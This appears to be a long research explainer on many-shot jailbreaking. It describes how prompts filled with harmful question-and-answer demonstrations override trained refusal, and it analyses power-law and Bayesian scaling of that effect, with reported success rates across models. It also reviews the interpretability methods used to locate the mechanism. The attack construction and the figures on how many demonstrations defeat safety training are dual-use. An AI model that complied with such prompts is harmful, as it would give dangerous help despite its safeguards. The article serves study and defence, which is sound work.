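# How Harmful In-Context Examples Override Trained Refusal in Language Models

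## Refusal training and the effect of harmful examples

A large language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies train such models further to make chat assistants, partly to teach them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. A prompt can undo this learned refusal without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the prompt opens with exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to answer a final request that it would normally refuse.

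### Examples, refusals and the chat template

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers first saw it clearly in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French translation, such a model will translate the next English word without being told to. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot. A demonstration is harmful if it shows an assistant answering a harmful request, and benign if the request is harmless.

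Models learn to refuse at a later stage of training than they learn general language ability. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on conversations with good replies, adjusting its weights to make those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. In both stages, the good reply to a harmful request is a refusal. The stages may not contribute equally. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) single out preference optimization, which trains on comparisons between better and worse replies, as the stage that stops benign demonstrations from raising harmful compliance.

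All of this training uses a fixed format, the chat template. Special tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) mark where each message begins and ends and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. After the user's last message, the template adds a few tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the reply follows them. These assistant-start tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference in what the model computes at these tokens must come from the text before them.

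The roles matter because training treats them differently. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), text with the user label may be rude, mistaken or harmful, while text with the assistant label usually shows the model following its rules. A harmful demonstration breaks this pattern by putting the assistant label on text that the trained assistant would have declined to write.

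### Many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks that used a handful of demonstrations were known by 2023. At the start of that year, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens. Within roughly a year, some could take in a million, enough for hundreds of demonstrations. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested prompts that used this extra room. They had a model without harmlessness training write answers to harmful questions, shuffled the question-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue and put the target request at the end.

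Anil and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 model. They used a classifier to identify refusals, and it agreed with human labels on 98% of 2,000 test cases. The table shows the percentage of replies that were harmful for each of four kinds of request.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
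| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Eight demonstrations had almost no effect, but 205 produced harmful answers to between two-fifths and three-quarters of the requests. Milder misbehaviour took fewer demonstrations. About eight examples of an assistant insulting people who had asked ordinary questions pushed the rate of insults past 50%. With around 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B all gave the undesirable answer to yes/no questions about psychopathic traits nearly every time.

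Those models are now several generations old, but newer models still show the effect. In its 2024 announcement of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic said it had already put mitigations in place. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, increased the number of harmful text demonstrations from 0 to 12, and the attack success rate rose from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5. Their demonstrations also contained small adversarial alterations, so these figures overstate the effect of plain examples. In tests of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that adding demonstrations sometimes lowered the success rate. They concluded that prompt length matters more than the number of examples.

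### The power law

A success rate is a blunt instrument when success is rare. Zero harmful replies in 512 attempts could mean a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion. So Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, whether or not it would ever produce that reply. They took the logarithm, flipped the sign and averaged over many requests. The result, the negative log-likelihood, goes down as the harmful reply becomes more probable. With *n* demonstrations it followed

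$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here *C* sets the height at which the curve starts, α sets how fast it falls, and *K* is the floor it approaches when *n* is very large. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, log *C* − α log *n*. Papers on this subject often call log *C* the intercept and α the exponent. A high intercept means that the harmful reply is improbable before the examples have had much effect. The exponent is the steepness of the line, which determines how far each doubling of the number of examples lowers it.

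The table uses invented numbers to illustrate why the distinction matters. The starting model has *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0. One kind of extra safety training doubles the intercept *C* to 16, while another cuts the exponent α to 0.1 without changing the intercept. Each cell gives the negative log-likelihood, with the corresponding probability in brackets.

| | 1 demonstration | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
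| Original model | 8 (0.03%) | 1 (37%) | 0.5 (61%) |
| Higher intercept | 16 (0.00001%) | 2 (14%) | 1 (37%) |
| Lower exponent | 8 (0.03%) | 5.3 (0.5%) | 4.6 (1%) |

The higher intercept makes the harmful reply about 3,000 times less probable after a single demonstration, but after 256 demonstrations the reply is as probable as it was after 64 in the original model. The number of demonstrations needed to reach a level *L* is (*C*/*L*)^(1/α), so when α is 0.5, doubling *C* only quadruples that number. Lowering the exponent instead has no effect on the one-demonstration prompt, but the harmful reply would then need about a billion demonstrations to reach a probability of 37%.

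The measured quantity covers every token of one specified reply, so it often runs into the hundreds. It tracks how easily harm can be elicited, but it is not a success rate. The formula breaks down at zero demonstrations, where *n*^(−α) is infinite, so the intercept is strictly the value at one demonstration. For small *n*, the team got a better fit by replacing *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*_c, where *n*_c is another fitted constant.

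### What training did to the curve

Anil and colleagues tracked how the curve changed during ordinary supervised and reinforcement training. The intercept rose, but the exponent did not fall. Reinforcement learning also tends to sharpen a model's probabilities in general, but they found this effect too small to explain the rise. They then trained directly against the attack, using prompts with up to ten demonstrations. In the supervised version they supplied harmless final replies, and in the reinforcement version the grader penalised harmful ones. The intercept rose again, and the exponent did not change.

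After enough training in the supervised experiment, benign demonstrations no longer made a benign reply more probable, because the model already gave one without them. Training had changed the model's default behaviour, but harmful demonstrations still influenced it about as much as before. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, interpret the same pattern as a lower prior probability of harmful behaviour, with the model still able to learn that behaviour from examples.

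Training can change the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including long attacks that end in a refusal. For attacks in the normal chat format, the line became flat or sloped slightly upwards on three of four test sets. On the fourth it still sloped downwards, but less than before. Jailbreaks almost disappeared at the longest prompts they tested. Their training attacks contained 8 to 65 demonstrations, which may explain why their results differ from those of Anil and colleagues, who used at most ten. Nobody has compared the two ranges on the same model, and the later experiment's 8,192-token window provides little evidence about prompts fifty times as long.

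### The same law on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also found similar power laws on six sets of harmless questions, including logic puzzles, trivia and common sense. They ran these on the base model for Anthropic's Claude 2.0, before its chat training. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on the harmful task, which fits the general finding that larger models tend to benefit more from examples. The team hypothesised that harmful demonstrations work through the same mechanism as any others. If so, a defence that disabled this mechanism would also remove the model's useful ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

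The hypothesis is reasonable, but a shared curve is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because many processes produce power laws. Identifying stronger evidence requires looking at how the network processes text.

### How information moves through the model

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. There is one such stream for each token position. At position *i* and layer ℓ the update is

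$$x_{i,\ell+1} = x_{i,\ell} + a_{i,\ell} + m_{i,\ell}$$

where *a* is the output of the attention heads and *m* the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network inside the layer. Researchers call any of these intermediate vectors an activation.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much weight to give each earlier token, takes a weighted mixture of what those tokens' streams contain, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. The MLP, by contrast, processes each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

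Token positions exchange information only through attention, so any effect the demonstrations have on the reply must pass through attention heads at some point, either directly from the demonstrations or through tokens in between. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. This makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on all of the input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) puts it in a study of a different behaviour.

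The additive structure is also why researchers talk about directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the residual stream, which often has thousands of dimensions. Researchers can measure how far an activation extends along a direction, add more of that direction to the activation, or remove it.

Anil and colleagues used this picture to show how a power law could arise. They assumed that a single head spreads its attention evenly over the final token of each demonstration and passes the average on to the last request. Each demonstration contributes a slightly different vector, but the average stabilizes as the number of demonstrations, *n*, grows. The gap between the expected probability of a harmful reply and its limit then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which is a power law with exponent 1. The head also always gives some attention to the first token of the prompt, and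 further demonstrations dilute that attention, which adds another term in 1/*n*. They did not test either idea in a real model. The derivation also doesn't specify whether the averaged vector represents a task, a character or a pattern to repeat, so we can't use the shape of the curve to choose between these explanations.

### Finding where the effect happens

Locating an effect means identifying the token position, layer and component (such as an attention head or an MLP) whose output changes the reply. A 2,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 64,000 combinations of position and layer, even before counting individual attention heads. Experimenters therefore often begin at the assistant-start tokens, where the model has access to the whole prompt but has not yet begun its reply.

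The easier part of the work is observing the model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier that uses them to predict some property of the prompt, such as whether the request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack in which someone writes the opening words of the assistant's reply in advance. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Yet across the four models in the study, probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That attack differs from a series of harmful demonstrations, but there too, a successful probe would not show that the model uses the information to refuse.

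Anil and colleagues averaged the difference between activations at the assistant's tag and at the user's tag over 1,000 conversations, which gave them a direction for "who is speaking". They then replaced the tags with unrelated words in other conversations. Over the first few exchanges, activations at the substitute words came to line up with the correct speaker. So examples measurably reorganise the residual stream, but this experiment doesn't establish whether compliance depends on that reorganisation.

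Researchers test whether an activation causes a behavior by changing the activation and observing the output. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream during a run. If this makes the model refuse harmless requests, the vector can produce refusal. Ablation removes a direction or a component's output. If refusal then disappears, the removed part was necessary for it. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prompts, one about the city of the Eiffel Tower and one about the city of the Colosseum. The second normally leads to "Rome". If inserting a single activation from the first run changes the answer to "Paris", that activation is sufficient to account for the difference between the two answers.

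For harmful demonstrations, the natural pair of prompts to compare is the same harmful request with and without the examples in front of it. An experimenter can copy an activation from the run that complies into the run that refuses and check whether the model now complies, then copy in the other direction and check whether it refuses. A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because a model may hold the same information in several places, in which case replacing one copy changes little.

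To show that demonstrations switch refusal off by moving activations along a particular direction, one needs evidence that they cause this movement and that reversing it restores refusal. Showing that steering along the direction switches refusal off is not enough, because demonstrations might do so through a different mechanism.

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of what harmful demonstrations change in a model. In the inferred-task account, the demonstrations change the model's estimate of what task it is doing, so that answering the request becomes the expected continuation. In the refusal-direction account, they push activations away from the direction in the residual stream that produces refusal. In the copying account, attention heads repeat the pattern of the earlier replies. In the persona account, the demonstrations shift the model into a different character that answers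 harmful requests.

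## The view that examples change the inferred task

A document that opens with ten dangerous questions, each followed by a helpful answer, will probably go on in the same way. A model trained to continue text should therefore predict an eleventh helpful answer. On the inferred-task account, harmful demonstrations work because they are evidence about what kind of text the model is reading, and enough of this evidence can outweigh safety training.

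### Inferring the concept behind a document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, traced this ability to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it has identified the text as a biography. Nobody labels the documents, so the model has to infer the type from the words so far. Xie and colleagues call this unobserved type a latent concept. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

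In symbols, the prediction is an average over concepts θ:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the posterior, the probability of a concept given the prompt. Each concept starts with a prior probability, which depends on how common that kind of document was in training. The examples in the prompt then shift probability from one concept to another.

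Prompts differ from ordinary documents, though. A biography almost never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every boundary between examples adds some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still converge on the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, if the right concept is distinguishable. It is distinguishable when the evidence against every wrong concept within one example, added up over the tokens, outweighs the error that the boundary introduces. Longer examples contain more evidence per boundary, so they should work better.

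The team tested this on GINC, an artificial dataset of about 10 million tokens generated by five hidden Markov models. (A hidden Markov model moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each.) Small transformers trained on GINC became more accurate when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. This in-context learning disappeared when the training text came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text.

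If examples can only select among concepts that a model already has, harmful demonstrations select one it learned in pretraining and teach it nothing new. The model presumably learned this concept from the many documents in which one person answers another's dangerous question. Safety training later made the model less likely to infer that concept by default.

### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Arora and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for how fast the posterior should move. In the simplest case, there are two possible tasks, complying with harmful requests and refusing them, with priors ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ that sum to 1. A demonstration of compliance has probability P⁺ under the complying task and a lower probability P⁻ under the refusing task. These per-example probabilities represent what the model has learned about each task, and the priors represent how readily it assumes each task.

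If the demonstrations are independent once the task is given, their probabilities multiply. After *n* of them, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{comply}\mid n) = \frac{(P^+)^{n}\rho^+}{(P^+)^{n}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{n}\rho^-}$$

The model then predicts the next reply by averaging the two tasks' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. That multiplies the complying term by P⁺ once more and the refusing term by P⁻:

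$$p(\text{next reply complies}\mid n) = \frac{(P^+)^{n+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{n+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{n}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{n}\rho^-}$$

The derivation so far assumes that all demonstrations are identical and equally informative. Real demonstrations vary, and a model processes them token by token, so Arora and colleagues multiplied *n* by a fitted constant *K*, the efficiency coefficient. The exponents become *Kn* + 1 in the numerator and *Kn* in the denominator. An ideal learner has a *K* of 1. If *K* is 0.1, a model needs ten demonstrations to move the posterior as far as an ideal learner would with one.

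Dividing the posterior for complying by the posterior for refusing gives a simpler expression:

$$\frac{p(\text{comply}\mid n)}{p(\text{refuse}\mid n)} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

The left side is the odds of complying, and the ratio P⁺/P⁻ is the likelihood ratio. On a logarithmic scale, the total starts low because of the prior, and each harmful demonstration adds a fixed amount to it. Zhang and colleagues use this logarithmic form for jailbreaks and add that safe demonstrations should subtract from the total. Their results match the predicted direction. With eight text demonstrations in GPT-5.4's prompt, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time when all eight were harmful and 12.2% of the time, barely above the rate without demonstrations, when only two were.

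### What a lower prior buys

Suppose that *K* is 1, the prior on complying is 0.001 and the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds of complying start at 1 to 999, and each demonstration doubles them. After ten demonstrations, the odds have grown 1,024-fold, so the two tasks are about equally probable. If further safety training makes the prior a thousand times lower, one in a million, it takes about ten more demonstrations, or about 20 in total, to reach even odds.

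| Demonstrations | Posterior for complying, prior 1 in 1,000 | Posterior for complying, prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.2% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |

The number of demonstrations needed for even odds is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\log(\rho^-/\rho^+)}{K\,\log(P^+/P^-)}$$

Because the prior appears only inside a logarithm, an attacker in this example needs just 3.3 more demonstrations each time the prior is cut tenfold. Weakening the evidence is far more effective. With the original prior, lowering the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.1 moves the even point from 10 demonstrations to about 72, and halving *K* doubles the number of demonstrations needed.

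The lesson resembles the one about the intercept and exponent of the power law, but the two laws make measurably different predictions. Raising the intercept in the power law multiplies the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given level, while lowering the prior in the Bayesian law adds a fixed number. If safety training moves the threshold for one behaviour from 50 to 200 demonstrations, the Bayesian law predicts that the same cut in the prior would move a threshold of 500 to 650, given the same *K* and likelihood ratio. The power law predicts that the same change of intercept would move it to 2,000, given the same exponent.

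### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues began with GINC because its true priors are known. They trained GPT-2-style models of 1 to 16 layers on text from five equally common hidden Markov models, then fitted the law to how each model's predictions improved with examples. Only models with at least three layers learned from examples. For those models, the fitted priors were roughly equal, like the true ones, and *K* generally rose with the length of the examples, as Xie and colleagues' theory suggests.

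They then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The six test sets were two reasoning benchmarks, three batches of yes/no questions about antisocial personality traits, and a many-shot jailbreaking set built from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On the jailbreaking set they recorded the probability of a fixed compliant opening phrase, which shows whether the model is starting to comply but not how harmful the rest of the reply would be.

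The table compares the fit with those of three other formulas: the power law, a bounded power law that stays finite at zero demonstrations, and a logistic curve, S-shaped in the logarithm of *n*. Each number is the typical gap between curve and data as a fraction of the average value, so lower is better. The last row averages the seven models' results on HarmBench alone.

| Data | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
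|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models, whole curve | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Toy models, predicting the rest from the first 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| Toy models after supervised fine-tuning | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Toy models after preference training | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Seven real models, all six test sets | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Seven real models, harmful requests only | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

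The Bayesian law did clearly better in one row, where it had to predict a whole curve from its first 5%. But when the fit could use the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average. On real models, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

All four laws fit the harmful requests badly, with a typical error of around 60% of the average value. This may be partly because models that rarely comply have a low average, which makes the relative error larger. The laws fit Llama 3.1 8B much better than the other models, with an error of 0.19 under the Bayesian law.

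Arora and colleagues also argue that formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. They conclude that the averaging-head sketch of Anil and colleagues can't be the real mechanism, because it predicts a pure power law. But the average gap in fit is less than 0.01, which is weak evidence for ruling out a mechanism.

The Bayesian law's advantage over the alternatives is that its parameters are interpretable. If they can be trusted, they show what safety training changed, which a power law's intercept does not.

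### What post-training changes

Arora and colleagues first fine-tuned each toy model on text from a single hidden Markov model, as a stand-in for safety training that favours one behaviour, and looked at which parameters changed. Past a certain amount of training, nearly all the prior probability jumped to the favoured task, and larger models needed more training for this to happen. Light fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the model's knowledge of the other tasks mostly intact, so examples could still bring those tasks back. Heavier fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too.

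Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, instead lowered the per-example probabilities within every task, including the favoured one. As training continued, it changed the shape of the curves until all four laws fitted poorly. So even in the toy setting, the idea that post-training only adjusts a prior holds for light supervised training but not for preference training.

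For a real case, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta trained further as a chat assistant. Instruct had lower fitted priors on answering harmful requests and on the three antisocial traits, but with enough demonstrations its posterior for these behaviours still rose until it saturated. They concluded that instruction tuning changes only the model's prior over tasks, not its knowledge of those tasks.

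Their own fitted values don't support the word "merely".

| Behaviour | *K*, Base | *K*, Instruct | P⁺, Base | P⁺, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Psychopathic and non-psychopathic answers | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

If tuning had changed only the prior, *K* and P⁺ would match across the two versions. But on harmful requests, P⁺, the fitted probability of opening with the compliant phrase when the posterior is saturated, fell from 85% in Base to 39% in Instruct. Some of the differences between the versions may come from Instruct's greater familiarity with the question-and-answer format, and the poor fits on harmful requests make the individual values unreliable. The safer reading is that tuning lowered the prior and changed other things as well, but demonstrations could still shift the posterior.

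The values of *K* are also very small. When *K* is 0.035, a hundred demonstrations count for as much as three and a half would in an ideal learner. An ideal learner would comply after only a few demonstrations, because a compliant reply should be very surprising under a task in which the model nearly always refuses. Real models take dozens or hundreds. *K* corrects for this difference, but Bayes' rule doesn't explain why it should be 0.035.

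The account also suggests another reading of Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning experiment, in which the line became flat on most test sets. Under the Bayesian law, the curve stays close to its starting level until the accumulated evidence has nearly cancelled the prior. If the prior is low enough, every prompt they tested may have been too short to reach that point, so the flat line does not establish that the model has stopped learning harmful behaviour from examples. Longer prompts would show whether the training had weakened the evidence or only delayed its effect.

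### Whether every demonstration counts the same

With *K* fixed, the law implies that each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds of complying. A rough check against published success rates suggests that later demonstrations add less than early ones. In Anil and colleagues' tests of Claude 2.0 on violent or hateful requests, the log-odds of a harmful reply rose by about 2.3 between 8 and 32 demonstrations and by about 2.3 again between 32 and 128, but the second increase took four times as many additional demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, the first four text demonstrations raised the log-odds by 1.2, the next four by 0.3 and the four after that by 0.5.

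Neither comparison refutes the law, because a success rate isn't a posterior. If some requests have a much lower prior than others, the model complies with the easier ones early and the average success rate then rises more slowly, even if every request follows the formula. Similar demonstrations may also repeat the same evidence. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a penalty for each pair of redundant examples. Some of their data fit the idea. When the demonstrations covered eight categories of harm instead of one, the success rate on GPT-5.4 rose from 26.2% to 41.9%. Still, the evidence per demonstration seems to shrink, and each correction for that lets the account fit a wider range of results.

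Coin flips allow a cleaner test because an ideal Bayesian's predictions are easy to calculate. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed open models sequences of flips and measured the probabilities the models gave to heads and tails. All the models began with a bias towards heads. Describing the coin as unfair had little effect on models without instruction tuning, but showing models a run of flips moved their predictions most of the way to the true rate.

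Gupta and colleagues then switched the coin halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. Plain Bayesian updating adapted too slowly to match the models. A version that gave older flips less weight matched much better, almost perfectly in some cases. In that version, each new flip reduces the weight of the prior and all earlier flips. At a discount of 0.9 per flip, all past evidence together never counts for more than ten flips, and the starting bias fades faster than it would under plain Bayesian updating. Nobody has shown that refusal behaves this way, but if it does, a low prior would protect a model even less than the worked example suggests.

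Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 whether sequences of heads and tails came from a random process. As they extended a repeating pattern, the model switched abruptly from being confident that the sequence was random to being confident that it was not. They interpret this as evidence that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis, whereas the formulas above average over several. If the same holds for harmful requests, each conversation may flip suddenly at its own threshold, and a gradual rise in the average success rate would reflect more conversations passing their thresholds.

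### The martingale objection

A curve of roughly the right shape is a weak requirement. Bayes' rule makes a stronger one for exchangeable data, that is, data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. After seeing *n* flips, a Bayesian must satisfy the martingale property:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k>0$$

Here Z stands for a coin flip. Suppose that a model sees 50 flips and predicts the next one. It then generates ten more flips, adds them to the prompt and predicts again, and repeats this many times. The generated flips add no information about the coin, so on average the prediction should not change. If it drifts, the model is learning from flips it made up.

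Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. Given 50 coin flips, the models generated either 25 or 100 more. With 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, GPT-4 being the main exception. With 100, models fell outside that range more often. When the team replaced the flips with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a version that described patients' symptoms in words. The team concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They deliberately used only small synthetic datasets, where the right answer is known.

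In the most direct reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the models are not exact Bayesians but dispute how much this matters. They measure how much worse it makes the models' predictions by counting the extra bits needed to encode the data with the model's probabilities instead of the ideal ones (a fair coin flip carries one bit). They first mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the model's probabilities. After 256 binary symbols, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. On a harder task, continuing number sequences generated by a linear relation with two inputs, the excess for the 7B model was 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

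Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a learner that predicts the frequencies it has seen so far, and so gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. The language models give such symbols some probability, as a Bayesian learner would. Their predictions were closer to the Bayesian learner's than to the frequency learner's, especially when there were few examples.

The objection weakens the part of the account of refusal that derives the scaling law, because the derivation assumes that demonstrations are independent and that their order makes no difference. It is less of a problem for Xie and colleagues' theory, whose model of pretraining text does not treat the examples in a prompt as independent. In their experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, even in a transformer trained on text generated from latent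 concepts. Order can also carry information in a conversation, where a switch from refusal to compliance suggests a different continuation from a switch from compliance to refusal.

The martingale result therefore rules out the claim that the model performs exact Bayesian inference, but not the looser claim that demonstrations shift the weight it gives to tasks it already knows. The looser claim is more plausible but predicts less.

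Nobody seems to have run the test on harmful demonstrations. It would be awkward to do because the model must extend the data by sampling from its own predictions, and a chat model normally writes only the assistant's half of a conversation. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for transformers that learn to make decisions from examples. The standard version can't generate suitable continuations, so the test required specially built variants.

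### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Transformers can do this kind of inference. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained some specifically for it and got results about as good as those of standard statistical methods. It is much harder to establish whether an ordinary chat model does it with harmful requests. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so earlier experiments can't separate real Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb that resemble it. Because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well, Arora and colleagues say only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with what models do, and don't claim to have proved that models are Bayesian learners.

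Other descriptions also fit the same curves. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats many-shot jailbreaking as implicit optimisation, in which reading the demonstrations affects the model somewhat like a few steps of fine-tuning.

The posterior formula alone also fails to predict some results. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, added demonstrations of safe behaviour to two kinds of defensive instruction. According to the formula, such demonstrations should always favour safety. They raised the rate of safe replies by 2.0% on average when the instruction gave the model the role of a safe assistant, but lowered it by 6.6% on average, and by 21.2% in the worst case, when the instruction described the task of producing safe responses. Wang and colleagues explain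 the drop by a separate mechanism, in which the extra text draws attention away from the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues collected activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. This is consistent with the model having a safe mode and a harmful mode, but also with any other process that makes activations differ between prompts full of compliant examples and prompts without them. The team didn't test whether moving activations from one cluster to the other changed refusal.

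The law's terms are not tied to specific parts of the network. A prior of 0.001 could correspond to a weak vector for the complying task, a strong activation along the refusal direction, or attention heads that copy the earlier replies only after many repetitions. All of these could produce the same curve as demonstrations accumulate, and only experiments that change the activations can distinguish them.

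## The view that examples write a task vector that displaces refusal

If a model infers a task from the examples in its prompt, its activations must represent that task somewhere. On harmless tasks, researchers have found a strong candidate, which they call a task vector. They take an activation from a prompt with demonstrations and insert it into a prompt without them, and the model then does the task. The proposed explanation for overridden refusal is that harmful demonstrations write such a vector near the end of the prompt, and that it affects the reply more strongly than the signal to refuse.

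### Extracting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, worked with prompts made of short pairs. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow". They proposed that the earlier layers compress the demonstrations *S* into a vector θ at the last arrow, and that the remaining layers apply θ to the query *x*:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = A(S)$$

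*T* is the whole model, *A* is the part that reads the demonstrations and *f* is the part that applies the rule. In an ordinary transformer, the early layers can also use the query and the later ones can still attend to the demonstrations, so Hendel and colleagues had to impose this split. They ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow after a chosen layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one. The second run contains no demonstrations and the saved vector contains nothing about corn, so if the model answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from the vector.

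They tried this on 18 tasks with seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vector worked best in the middle layers, where it kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with the demonstrations in the prompt. Without the vector or the demonstrations, accuracy was only 10–20%.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to refusal because it set two tasks against each other. They inserted the vector for one task while the models could still attend to demonstrations of a different task in the prompt. In three such pairs, the models did the vector's task 77%, 78% and 95% of the time.

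### Finding the heads that write it

Overwriting a whole activation moves a lot of information besides the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that bring the task information to the last token. They used those heads' outputs to build a more selective vector, called a function vector, for tasks such as producing antonyms.

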